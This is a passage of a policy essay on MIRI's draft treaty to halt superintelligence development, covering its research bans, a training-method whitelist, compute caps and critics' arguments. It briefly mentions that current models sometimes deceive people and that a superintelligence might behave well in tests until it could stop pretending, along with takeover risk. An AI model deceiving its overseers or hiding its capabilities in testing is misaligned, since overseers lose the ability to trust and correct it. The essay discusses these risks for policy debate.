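The procedure for ordinary changes is unclear. Article VIII refers to Article III for the process, but Article VIII is missing from Article III's list of articles whose technical definitions the Coalition Technical Body may propose to change. It is also missing from a similar list in Article XIV, which covers revisions. This looks like a drafting mistake, because the commentary on Article XIII is written as if officials can update the definition of Restricted Research through Article III. If the omission stood, a lasting change might require a formal amendment, which needs the agreement of every council member.

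### The AI Technique Whitelist

Article VIII lists what people may not research. The AI Technique Whitelist, which is not in the supplement's treaty, would instead list the methods people may use in training runs above 10^22 FLOP. Any other method would be banned at that scale. Inspectors would check the training code against the list before a run could start.

The Whitelist would help enforce the ban on research. Someone who secretly developed a better training method could not use it openly in a monitored data centre, and an unfamiliar method in the code would be evidence of prohibited research.

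The Whitelist would also block harmless new methods until the Coalition Technical Body added them. If a researcher invented a way to make models more honest, nobody could try it in a run above 10^22 FLOP until it was listed. The draft does not state whether the agency's exceptions to the training limits, which can cover safety evaluations, also suspend the Whitelist.

How restrictive the list would be depends on how specific its entries were. If it listed only "gradient descent", the general procedure for adjusting weights to reduce errors, many new training methods would be allowed. If it listed particular versions with particular settings, developers would need permission for routine adjustments. The draft contains no sample entries, but it lets officials approve a set of small changes in advance so that developers can make them during a run.

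The Whitelist does not cover prompting because the list applies only to training. The draft defines a training run as a process that optimizes a model's parameters, which include its weights. A prompt, the text a user gives to a finished model, can greatly improve the answer but does not change the weights. The draft's definition of methods used to create frontier models excludes prompting for the same reason.

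That makes sense as a rule for inspectors, who can review a training run before it starts but can't review everything people type. But it leaves a gap. In the commentary on Article XIII, Scher and colleagues warn that a new prompting method could make an old model perform much better on some critical test, and they want the Coalition Technical Body to watch for this.

### "Only" some research, or all of it

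The commentary on Article VIII describes a much broader ban than the article does. Scher and colleagues write that the ban would need to cover "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train", as well as research that might make them more capable. This includes research on better inference algorithms, although the article's item on methods mentions only training.

The article covers research that *would materially* advance progress toward ASI, but the commentary extends this to research that *might* help at all. For example, a paper with a one-in-ten chance of making training 5% cheaper is covered by the commentary but not, on any ordinary reading, by the article.

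In a real treaty the article would bind governments, and the commentary would at most help to interpret it. But MIRI wants, among other things, to stop the steady threefold yearly gain in efficiency, and the narrow reading would not do that. A paper that cuts the FLOP needed by 10% is hardly dramatic. If the gains from such papers multiply, however, 11 of them cut the FLOP needed to 0.9^11, or about 31%, of the original amount. That is slightly more than a year's progress at the usual rate, and the article's limit would not have stopped any of the 11 papers.

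The Research Controls division could avoid this by treating any efficiency gain as a material advance toward ASI. The rule would then be strong enough, but the word "only" would no longer exempt much machine-learning research.

### Six invented papers

The following papers are imaginary. The draft leaves the choice between Controlled and Banned to officials, so the verdicts are estimates based on the article and its commentary. The supplement's treaty does the same, so the last column shows only whether the work is Restricted.

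| Invented paper | Draft agreement | Treaty in the book's supplement |
|---|---|---|
| An optimizer that halves training cost | Probably Banned | Restricted |
| A low-bandwidth training method | Almost certainly Banned | Restricted |
| A medical-image classifier | Free | Free |
| An interpretability method that also improves training | Unclear | Restricted |
| A prompting technique | Unclear, probably free | Free |
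| A more efficient memory chip | Probably Banned if made for AI chips, otherwise unclear | Restricted if made for AI chips, otherwise unclear |

**The optimizer.** An optimizer is the rule that decides how much to change each weight after an error. The inventor of one that halves the compute needed for training could argue that this is not "dramatic", since the field achieves as much in under eight months. But an optimizer can work in almost any large training run, and this one would cut the time 16 H100s need to reach today's prohibited level of training from two years to one. Officials who followed the commentary would ban it. If they did not, developers still could not use it in large runs until it was on the Whitelist. The supplement's treaty is harder to dispute because its definition names optimizers.

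The low-bandwidth method is the easiest of the restricted cases. If it lets people train large models over ordinary internet connections, it could enable ASI development outside monitored facilities and make compliance harder to verify. Scher also uses decentralized training as his example of research that governments might prohibit to protect verification. The researchers' motives would probably make no difference, because even if they wanted to help hospitals train a shared model without exchanging patient records, someone else could use the same method to hide a prohibited training run. A version that worked only for small medical models might be Controlled instead.

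Neither text would restrict research on a program that uses existing methods to find tumours in scans. The draft agreement names medical diagnosis as an exempt application, and the supplement's treaty has no category of restricted research that covers it. If training took more than 10^22 FLOP, the developers would still have to report the run and get approval, though the Coalition Technical Body could presume approval for medical technology. They would lose the exemption if they invented a new network design that also made general-purpose models more capable.

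Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, partly to find out whether it is safe. MIRI wants a halt to give this work more time, but Article VIII has no exemption for safety research. Suppose researchers develop a tool that shows which parts of a network are learning nothing, then find that removing those parts makes training 30% cheaper. Officials might classify the tool as Controlled and the training method as Banned. But a competent reader of a paper on the tool could probably work out the training method, so classifying them separately might not keep the method secret.

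Under the draft, each country would set up a secure system for reporting and containing such discoveries when they are made by accident, and would pass the reports to the Research Controls division. Although authors would know whom to tell, they would still not know whether they could ever publish the safety result.

None of the four listed items clearly covers the prompting technique, because prompting is not a training method. However, the list may be incomplete, the commentary covers inference, and the article's opening sentence covers anything that materially advances toward ASI. A paper on getting clearer summaries would be allowed, but a prompt that enabled an old model to do much of an AI researcher's job might not be, and the Director-General could restrict it at once. The supplement's treaty is more lenient here, since its definition of methods excludes prompting.

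Whether the draft agreement would restrict research on memory chips depends largely on where the chips are used. High-bandwidth memory feeds data to an AI chip's processor, and the agreement already requires inspectors to monitor its production. Article VIII lists advances in fabricating chip components, however small, so it would cover a better way to make this memory. It is a little less clear whether it would cover a better design, because the item on design mentions AI chips but not components. Officials would probably treat the two alike. Research on memory for phones should be unrestricted, unless the same advance also works in AI chips, as advances in manufacturing often do.

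### The problem of definition

Article II of the draft agreement defines ASI as an AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can test an idea for that property. For training, the draft sets numerical limits, and if a developer exceeds them without authorization, governments must assume the developer is trying to build ASI, whatever the developer says. Article VIII has no comparable rule for research, so officials would have to judge what a paper might eventually lead to.

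Before MIRI's team published the November draft, a corporate lawyer who has worked for technology companies criticized campaigns to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at about human level, for this kind of vagueness. If the law prohibits "systems that could cause extinction", the lawyer argued, companies will tell their legal departments to find a way around it. The former US ban on assault weapons was at least clear, because it listed specific models and features and banned new magazines that held more than ten rounds. The lawyer accepted that a campaign can use a simple slogan, but wanted campaigners to have thresholds ready when a legislator asks for them.

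One reply was that the assault weapons ban shows the problem with detailed lists. Many of the listed features had little to do with how deadly a gun was, so powerful hunting rifles stayed legal. On this view, governments should publish a list of prohibited activities and state that any new, unlisted route to superintelligence is also forbidden. The lawyer answered that companies would exploit the ambiguity.

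Scher and colleagues avoid a tight definition for a similar reason. If the agreement covered only machine learning, they argue, researchers might develop a new kind of AI outside the definition and race ahead with it. They also admit that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining to clearly exclude harmless systems such as spellcheckers. They propose that a permanent body of officials decide case by case what is covered, as US officials do for nuclear secrets.

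This is a reasonable way to deal with companies looking for loopholes, because the division can close loopholes as it finds them. It is much less helpful to researchers who want to obey the rules and need to know before starting a project whether it is legal. The draft could help them by adding a deadline for answers, published decisions and a right of appeal, even without a better definition of ASI.

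One reader of the draft suggested two tests that would be easier to apply, offering them as rough ideas to prompt better ones. The first would require researchers to declare a specific task, such as predicting how proteins interact, and stick to it. Under the second, governments would ban any system that still works well when other researchers copy it into another field. But a standard image classifier built to find tumours can also learn to identify birds, so the second test would ban the one paper in the table that everyone seems to want to allow.

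A member of MIRI's team replied that they did not have good answers about the details of Article VIII and might work on them next. Scher's paper, which followed in June 2026, covers verification and leaves what to restrict out of scope. However, Scher expects most realistic definitions of what is restricted to be harder to enforce than a ban on all new training, which would only require monitoring software to distinguish training from inference.

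He does give an example of a measurable rule. An agreement could require that code make up no more than 5% of a model's training data, and that the finished model score below some threshold on tests of AI research ability. Inspectors could check a model against those limits, at least roughly, but the inventor of an optimizer could not use them to decide whether to publish it.

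## The case for keeping AI research open

Most opponents of MIRI's research restrictions apply a broader view of powerful technology to AI. They think people should be free to study it and share what they learn, and that governments should focus on harmful uses. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out a full version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and argue that it may transform the economy, but over decades, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent.

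Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on separating AI methods from the products people build with them and from how people use those products. After Edison opened his first generating station, electricity took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and the work inside them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to meet similar delays, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. They think the benefits and risks both come mainly from deployment, so how fast researchers improve methods has little direct bearing on either. If they are right, a government would do better to focus on deployment than to restrict papers on training methods.

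This reasoning doesn't address MIRI's main fear, because a misaligned ASI might do its damage before any business had adopted it. In a follow-up essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that criminals also don't have to wait for organisations to reorganise around AI. So their case against restrictions can't rest on slow adoption alone.

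### Resilience or nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" for policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licences for developers and bans on open weights. MIRI's publication limit would similarly restrict access to research methods. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing society to absorb harm wherever it comes from, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they contrast it with "the false comfort of prediction". Under this approach, governments would fund defences, build early warning systems, protect whistleblowers and require companies to report accidents.

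Kapoor and Narayanan argue that nonproliferation is impractical because too many people already know how to build capable models. Many organisations share their complete code, data and training methods, and better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost of building such models. Governments would need increasingly harsh measures to enforce the restrictions. They add that a single breakthrough in cheap training could undo the whole policy, and that the damage would be greater if society had relied on it instead of preparing.

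MIRI agrees with nearly all of this, and its case for restricting research starts from the same falling costs and fear of a breakthrough. But Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that societies shouldn't depend on barriers that research will wear away, while MIRI concludes that governments should stop the research.

Kapoor and Narayanan think nonproliferation can gain a few months at most, because open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones. But companies have kept that gap small while researchers publish freely and Chinese firms race to catch up, so the gap is poor evidence of how much time a joint American and Chinese halt would gain.

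Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that openness carries a risk. They think most resilience policies would help whatever AI turns out to be. The exceptions are open model releases and greater competition, which would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these policies cautiously and being ready to change course. This is the weakest point in their case as it applies to publication, because a published method, unlike a government funding programme, can't be taken back.

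### What outsiders can find

The usual scientific argument for openness is that more people can look for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool that Epic, a medical-records company, developed to warn hospitals about sepsis. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly predicting a diagnosis a doctor had already made. Narayanan and Kapoor use the example to explain why AI spreads slowly in medicine, but it also shows how a developer can overlook a basic error in its own system.

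Outsiders may also find dangers that developers miss. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if only a few companies have the expertise to build the best models, only those companies' researchers have the deep access that safety research needs. MIRI accepted a similar drawback when it made most of its own research private, which meant less outside criticism.

The draft agreement partly addresses the concern about losing outside scrutiny. It would not restrict weights that have already been released, so outsiders could keep examining those models. It would also stop companies from building much stronger models in private, which would leave fewer new dangers for outsiders to miss. Accepting this reply doesn't require believing that AI could cause extinction, but it does depend on the halt working.

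If officials banned a method as dangerous, outside scientists couldn't read the paper to check whether the officials were right. A safety technique that also made training cheaper might be restricted as capabilities research and never reach the people who could use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about relying on too few models. In the 2000s, computer worms spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows and had the same flaws. If thousands of products use one AI model, an attacker who finds a weakness in it can exploit them all. This is a good objection to a plan that lets a few licensed companies continue to develop AI while everyone else stops. It applies less to MIRI's proposed halt, which would stop those companies too, although they would keep any secrets they already had.

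### Whether defenders can keep up

Open research also makes defensive tools more widely available. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which criminals send convincing emails to steal passwords. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the user wants it for marketing or fraud, so the best defences are email filters, browser warnings and staff training. AI can strengthen defences too. Google has added language models to its fuzzing tools, which feed a program unusual inputs to find bugs. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that restrictions would take such tools away from defenders while determined attackers trained their own models.

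Kapoor and Narayanan point out that for years anyone could download automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders made good use of these tools because they had deeper access than attackers to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan argue similarly that an attacker with an AI's instructions for making a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic biology products and track dangerous substances.

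Scher and colleagues reply that some technologies favour attack. Biological weapons may be one, if they are cheap to use and almost impossible to defend against. Even where defenders eventually win, attackers may have the advantage at first. For example, people may eventually secure all critical computer systems, but AI will probably be able to attack those systems before that work is finished. Scher and colleagues also expect that an ASI could invent new kinds of weapon, perhaps using advanced nanotechnology.

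MIRI's point about timing addresses the argument while accepting its premises. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves recall a time when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and they expect AI to put poorly defended schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. They accept that holding back a new capability for a while can help defenders prepare. But this supports a delay of months, perhaps longer for biology. To justify stopping a field of research for decades, MIRI has to appeal to weapons that only an ASI could invent, so this part of its reply depends on its premise that ASI is possible and would be catastrophic.

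Defenders mostly need good models and rarely need to know how to train them, and the draft would let them keep using existing ones. They would lose little if the halt held, because attackers wouldn't get better models either. But if some attackers evaded it, defenders would have to face them with older models.

### The power to license research

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute and a former chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission, criticises the book's policy chapters in his Reason article *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that their measures wouldn't make much difference to most people's daily lives or to state power. Chilson calls this "astoundingly casual authoritarianism". He thinks a complete ban on AI research, enforced by militarised international bodies, would put the world on a permanent wartime footing.

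Chilson was reviewing the book, and the ban he describes is broader than the one in the November draft, which exempts specific applications. But officials could broaden the draft's ban without a new treaty by redefining what counts as Restricted Research.

Kapoor and Narayanan consider an intervention more extraordinary if it acts on predicted harms, restricts people who aren't causing the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. The more of these apply, the stronger the justification must be. The first two clearly apply to MIRI's research rules. As for the third, countries could ratify MIRI's proposed treaty in the normal way, but its Director-General could then ban a line of work overnight, and researchers would have no right of appeal.

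Kapoor and Narayanan also expect government powers over AI research to grow. Nuclear controls work as well as they do because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI methods have no physical equivalent, so each advance would bring pressure for another restriction, until governments controlled much of what people could build, publish and research. In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions online. Congress eventually passed a version that covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the history is mixed, since Americans accepted much wider government surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite.

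The writer SE Gyges is more concerned about who would benefit from restrictions. *Some Rough Notes on AI Policy* calls AI training "a core freedom of speech and academic freedom issue", because most people who train models are doing harmless academic or expressive work. Gyges would still let governments require disclosure and supervision of the largest and most advanced training runs, as long as they applied the rules even-handedly. Gyges's cautionary examples are nuclear regulation, which many people see as a way to kill projects with red tape, and housing regulation, which they see as a way to enrich existing landlords. A licensing system for AI research could similarly block projects or enrich the companies already ahead.

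Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse several parts of their agreement, including the tracking of researchers, but argue that the present course is worse. If a private company builds an artificial superintelligence that obeys its owners, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world, with almost no public oversight. A halt would give countries time to set up better institutions. Scher and colleagues also note that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts the publication of nuclear research. To limit abuse, they suggest narrow powers, transparency and joint control by several countries.

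This reply doesn't depend on the premise about extinction, because it assumes an ASI that does what its owners want. It also assumes that ASI is achievable, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt, and it compares the agreement only with an unrestricted race between secretive companies. An advocate of openness could answer that publishing the methods would stop any one company from getting so far ahead. MIRI would then have to argue that wider access gives more people the chance to build an ASI that kills everyone, which does depend on the premise about extinction.

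The precedents are less reassuring than Scher and colleagues suggest. They show that a democracy can restrict some research and remain a democracy, but not that researchers under such rules are treated fairly. The draft's articles do little to guarantee fair treatment.

### A speculative danger and a certain loss

Any effective ban would stop some useful research, while the catastrophe it is meant to prevent may never have been possible. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative risk", meaning that nobody knows whether its true probability is zero and further research might settle the question. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. They were uncertain about the path it was already on, and more measurements resolved that uncertainty. By contrast, a forecast that nuclear war has a 10% chance of happening in the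 next decade mostly reflects the unpredictability of events, which more observation won't remove.

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should treat misalignment more like a possible asteroid strike, by funding research on whether the danger is real and preferring measures that do some good either way. They put little trust in estimates of the probability of doom. An insurer can count past car accidents and a poker player can calculate odds from the deck, but AI forecasters have neither similar past cases nor a precise model, and their estimates can differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor also believe a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

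MIRI's answer is that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, and that developers can't tell in advance which model will be dangerous. This reply rests squarely on the extinction premise. A 10% chance of a serious disaster from which people could recover wouldn't justify decades of restrictions on research. Nor does the reply settle the question of legitimacy, since someone who reasonably thinks the risk is close to zero would still lose a freedom. (On the other hand, few safety laws would survive if every reasonable objector had a veto.)

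The asteroid comparison helps Narayanan and Kapoor less than it seems to, because astronomers could track YR4 from a safe distance with years to spare, while AI researchers learn about the dangers of more capable systems largely by building them. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that companies try out a system on unimportant work before trusting it with important work, so one that took instructions disastrously literally would fail early. They acknowledge that some leading models already deceive people, but they regard this as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it. People who fear superintelligence expect it to behave well in every test until it is powerful enough to stop pretending. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether clear evidence of danger would arrive while people could still act on it.

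Chilson rejects the premise for another reason. He argues that Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as both predicting and steering the world, and so assume from the start that an intelligent machine will pursue goals. He says language models only predict. He also points out that people have farmed for millennia without understanding biochemistry, and that nobody fully understands or controls a market. His point about definitions is fair, but his description of AI is out of date, because companies now train models to carry out long tasks on their own. Kelsey Piper, who reviewed the book for The Argument in *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, had an AI modify a computer game for her, and it succeeded on the first try.

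### Critics who take the danger seriously

Piper agrees with MIRI that nobody should be building superintelligence, and she sees no reason for a democratic society to allow it. But she doubts that the world will accept a ban without proof that superintelligence is possible, close and uncontrollable. Yudkowsky's answer, as she reports it, is that you ground a plane with an even chance of crashing before the engineers investigate. Piper accepts that waiting for proof would be too risky if a laboratory might stumble into superintelligence overnight, but she found that scenario the weakest part of the book's argument. She disagrees with MIRI about evidence and politics, and does not defend a right to do the research.

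Jakub Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, also thinks the book leaves a gap here. He doesn't see why Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sharp break between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first one that could kill everyone. Without such a break, each generation of AI might help researchers make the next one safe, and measures less drastic than a halt could be valuable. Scher and colleagues call a plan like this "an irresponsible gamble" because they think early human-level systems might be unable to solve the problem quickly, or might not be trustworthy enough to try. These are reasons to doubt the plan, but they don't establish that there would be a sharp break.

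Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who has done safety research at OpenAI, liked *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and wants governments to be much more cautious. In the comments under his post about the book, he says he thinks people should ask for things like more regulation for safety and transparency, and more alignment research. A research ban isn't among his examples.

Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible* (September 2025), argues that the book's "draconian" rules on chips follow from very specific beliefs. One is that the danger will come from a single AI that no other system can check. Another is that this AI will improve its own code so much that the amount of computing it has will hardly matter. Collier worries about superintelligent AI herself, but she thinks people will get more than one chance to make it safe if progress is continuous. Yudkowsky told her that his argument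 doesn't depend on a sudden leap. He has a point about the research rules, since steady gains in efficiency would be enough to undermine a limit on chips. But imposing the limit now, before there is more evidence, is much harder to defend if there will be years of warning.

The philosopher William MacAskill comes closest to explaining how holding back research might backfire. In the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he calls the risk of an AI takeover high but not extremely high, mentioning a range of 1% to 40% and giving his own estimate as 1% to 10%. He supports government monitoring of computing and wants the option to slow AI down later. But he would rather pursue many smaller measures at once than rely entirely on a ban he thinks will almost certainly not happen. He recalls talking to someone who could have doubled charitable funding for AI safety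 but equated the cause with stopping AI, which they thought was foolish.

MacAskill also thinks a badly designed ban could do harm. In a passage of his review quoted by a commenter on the LessWrong copy of the discussion, he warns that stopping the leaders would let others catch up, leaving more competitors if the race resumed. Scher and colleagues share the concern. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a deal between the two countries without global enforcement might gain a couple of years. They propose including every country, which meets MacAskill's objection only if nearly every country able to build advanced AI stops.

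One of MacAskill's thought experiments is relevant to publication limits, though he doesn't discuss them directly. He imagines that researchers had already found algorithms of human-level efficiency by the Dartmouth conference of 1956, where AI began as a field. Computers had very little power then, so AI could have improved only as fast as people built more of them. He thinks this would have been safer, because building hardware is slower and easier to control than improving software. One commenter objected that AI would have begun to improve itself, slowly but unstoppably, before anyone had thought about alignment.

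If MacAskill is right, holding back algorithms is risky while large numbers of powerful chips exist. Once the restrictions ended or failed, developers could apply years of delayed ideas to all that hardware at once. MIRI's draft would limit how people use the chips but leave the hardware in place.

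## Proposals between a ban and open publication

If MacAskill is right that holding back hardware is safer than holding back algorithms, governments could limit chips and leave research alone. Several people who want to stop superintelligence have proposed roughly that. Others want to keep the most valuable methods secret, only so that their own country can use them first. Since 2019, AI researchers have also tried voluntarily holding back some of their own work.

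### Capping computing and leaving research free

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to prevent superintelligence mainly by limiting computing. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes capping the total computing used to produce any model's output at 10^27 FLOP, and the speed at which a model runs at 10^20 FLOP a second, about what 100,000 H100s can do at full speed. The first cap is a thousand times the draft agreement's limit on training, and no model had reached it when he wrote in March 2025.

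Below the caps, Aguirre would rely on liability and licensing for systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous. Developers would be strictly liable for any harm these systems caused, meaning they would have to pay even if they had been careful. A developer could avoid this liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow or passive, or that people could reliably control it. Aguirre also thinks it would be wise to forbid a few kinds of development outright, such as building systems that can improve themselves without human help. But none of his main provisions would stop anyone from publishing a better training method.

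He argues for concentrating on hardware because governments can enforce restrictions on chips, which are much harder to copy and move than software. Regulators could require a chip to stop working unless its licence was regularly renewed, or to connect only to other approved chips. They could also check where a chip was by timing its reply to a message, because no signal travels faster than light. Officials would need the cooperation of a few large companies, but would not have to judge what any paper might lead to.

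*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar "Compute Pause Button" for temporarily halting large training runs. Most of its mechanisms, including chip registries and limits built into the hardware, come from earlier work by MIRI's researchers, so its proposals on chips differ little from MIRI's.

Both proposals concede that better algorithms would weaken a cap. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect new methods to soon make any fixed threshold outdated, so they want a panel of experts to revise the threshold regularly. Regulators could act on the panel's advice quickly, as the European Commission can when it updates the computing thresholds in the EU's AI Act. The panel would track models' scores on broad tests of ability and lower the threshold when a model matched an earlier score with less computing.

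Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computing needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable AI systems improved at that rate, he writes, a limit on computing would not stay useful for long. In five years, a training run at his cap would match one that uses about 100 times as much computing today. He suggests lowering the caps or, if computing stops mattering much, regulating systems by their risks and capabilities instead.

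Revising the cap has the same problems MIRI found with its own limits. A sudden advance might come without warning, and inspectors would struggle to find very small clusters. The cap might also speed up the research that undermines it. Aguirre expects companies that can't build bigger systems to invest in improving smaller ones, which he sees as good for the industry.

MIRI replies that limiting only one input lets AI keep improving through the other. But researchers need computing to try out new algorithms, so a cap on chips might slow algorithmic progress too. Peter Barnett of MIRI tested this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). He catalogued 36 innovations used to train two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, estimated how much computing the original researchers had used for each one, and counted how many would have fit under various caps.

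About half of the algorithmic innovations studied would have been possible even if no project could use more computing than it took to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019. A limit of eight H100s per project would also have allowed about half. The experiments in the transformer paper took roughly 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total, which a single H100 could do in half a day at full speed. The draft agreement would require approval for training runs starting at 250 times that amount.

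These estimates leave out failed experiments and much of the later work needed to show that a method still helps at large scale. They cover only the main stage of training and only open models. But researchers who were short of computing would probably use it more carefully than these teams did. I think the trend is a more important qualification. Among innovations that took a significant amount of computing, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median will reach the draft agreement's upper limit for a training run, 10^24 FLOP, in 2028. A strict cap on chips might then slow research more than it would have in the past.

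How much this matters depends on how long governments want to halt AI development. In July 2025, MIRI's team wrote in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* only that it "may also be necessary" to restrict algorithmic progress, depending on how capable AI was by the time of a halt. A year later, Barnett (2026) went further in *The Closing Window*, saying that governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. He cites estimates that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At a factor of 60, the illegal two-year run on 16 H100s would take 12 days after one year of progress.

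So Aguirre's approach could work for a short pause, and perhaps for a few years if progress is near the bottom of the range, but it is poorly suited to a halt lasting decades. Yet MIRI's latest advice on immediate steps for governments closely resembles it. Barnett recommends tracking chips, keeping their supply chain concentrated, developing ways to monitor them, following AI capabilities and starting diplomacy. None of these steps would restrict research, although he classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

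### Guarding secrets for national advantage

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, agrees with MIRI that some algorithms are too dangerous to share. In *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay from June 2024, he argued that the United States should keep them secret and build superintelligence first. Much of the essay's urgency comes from its forecast of human-level AI by 2027. Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that this forecast rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny.

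In *Lock Down the Labs*, the security chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that new algorithms would soon matter more than 10 or 100 times as much computing power. He wrote that thousands of people at American AI companies had access to the most important secrets, but only dozens needed to know the details of any one breakthrough. Companies could vet those people, monitor them and keep them apart from other teams. He pointed to trading firms that keep their methods secret even though an employee could reveal them in an hour's conversation. Later, with government help, researchers would work in rooms built for classified material, use data centres cut off from the internet and have less freedom to leave their jobs.

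Aschenbrenner accepts that security would slow research, but he argues that America is better off making progress at 90% speed and keeping the results than going at full speed while China steals everything. If you are worried about safety, the best reason for his plan is that a developer with a lead of one or two years could stop for six months to work on alignment. A lead of one or two months probably wouldn't be long enough for that.

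Under both Aschenbrenner's plan and MIRI's, a researcher would face background checks and couldn't post the work online. But officials applying the draft agreement would probably ban the hypothetical optimizer that halves training costs, while under Aschenbrenner's plan an American company would use it in its next big training run.

Barnett and Scher acknowledge that protecting algorithmic secrets would help the United States keep its lead and also make a later halt easier, by keeping those methods from spreading. They add that if the government brought AI development into one national project, it would have fewer developers to stop. But a secret national project could make an international halt harder to agree on. Barnett points out that governments may refuse to let inspectors into classified research programmes, and that rivals would need to check for such programmes even if none existed.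 For two powers that don't trust each other, this seems to me a bigger effect than those that make a halt easier.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) accept only part of Aschenbrenner's approach. They count research ideas, along with model weights, as the core information that AI companies should protect. However, they want security good enough to stop terrorists and insiders, and call security against a rival superpower "implausible". Such security could take years to achieve, and it would drive away talent because more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals and many others would struggle to get a security clearance.

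Hendrycks and colleagues also reject a national race for superintelligence. They argue that a secret project would be large enough to see from space, and that China would have strong reasons to sabotage it. They think the threat of sabotage already discourages each power from trying to dominate the other, and that making it explicit could delay superintelligence. They don't intend the standoff to last for decades. The standoff also depends on imperfect secrecy. Barnett and Scher note that security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to see what is going on.

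Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium because armies want the abilities it would forbid and a treaty without verification would be ineffective. MIRI's proposal is mandatory and includes verification, so only the objection about armies applies to it.

The weakest part of the case for national secrecy is that secrecy may do a lot of harm and little good. According to the LessWrong post *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, security that could withstand attacks by a state would slow safety research "a lot", as well as capabilities research. That would use up some of the time that the lead was supposed to provide. A group of about 40 people from across the industry is working to give American companies the option of such security within three years, according to *Security*, a talk by one of its leaders published by FAR.AI. Even perfect security wouldn't stop Chinese researchers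 from finding the same methods themselves. Aschenbrenner expected American companies to be years ahead by default if they could keep their secrets, but Scher and colleagues put the gap at about six months in late 2025. Aschenbrenner could reply that the gap is small because the secrets leaked, which outsiders can't easily check.

### Restraint by researchers themselves

Researchers can also hold back work voluntarily. The best-known trial of this was OpenAI's release of GPT-2. In February 2019, OpenAI announced the model but released only the smallest of four versions, because it feared that people would use the largest to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released the others in stages while it and outside researchers looked for misuse. The largest came out that November, after OpenAI had found no strong evidence of harm.

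Staged release gives people time to prepare and lets the developer stop if something goes wrong. But by August, two recent graduates had trained and released their own copy of the largest version. They could do this because OpenAI had published a paper on the method, even though it withheld the weights. From MIRI's point of view, the method was more important to withhold, since it can help people train many models, including more powerful ones.

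In 2020, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe analysed when publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. This depends on whether attackers would have found the knowledge anyway, how well each side can use it, and whether a fix can spread quickly. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders, because the company can write a patch and send it to every user. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers not to assume that the same holds for their work, since many of the weaknesses AI can exploit are in people and institutions, which are much harder to fix.

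Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis is useful for thinking about a tool for making fake videos, but less useful for thinking about a cheaper way to train models. Kapoor and Narayanan could accept the analysis, as could MIRI, and they could still disagree about what to publish. Kapoor and Narayanan would say that defenders benefit from better models too. MIRI would say that the training method should stay secret because there is no defence against a misaligned superintelligence.

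In 2021, the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and research groups, released recommendations for publishing AI research responsibly. It asked researchers to describe possible harms in their papers, and research leaders to consider those harms early in a project. It also suggested that conferences review especially risky papers separately, somewhat like biologists and cryptographers have tried to do.

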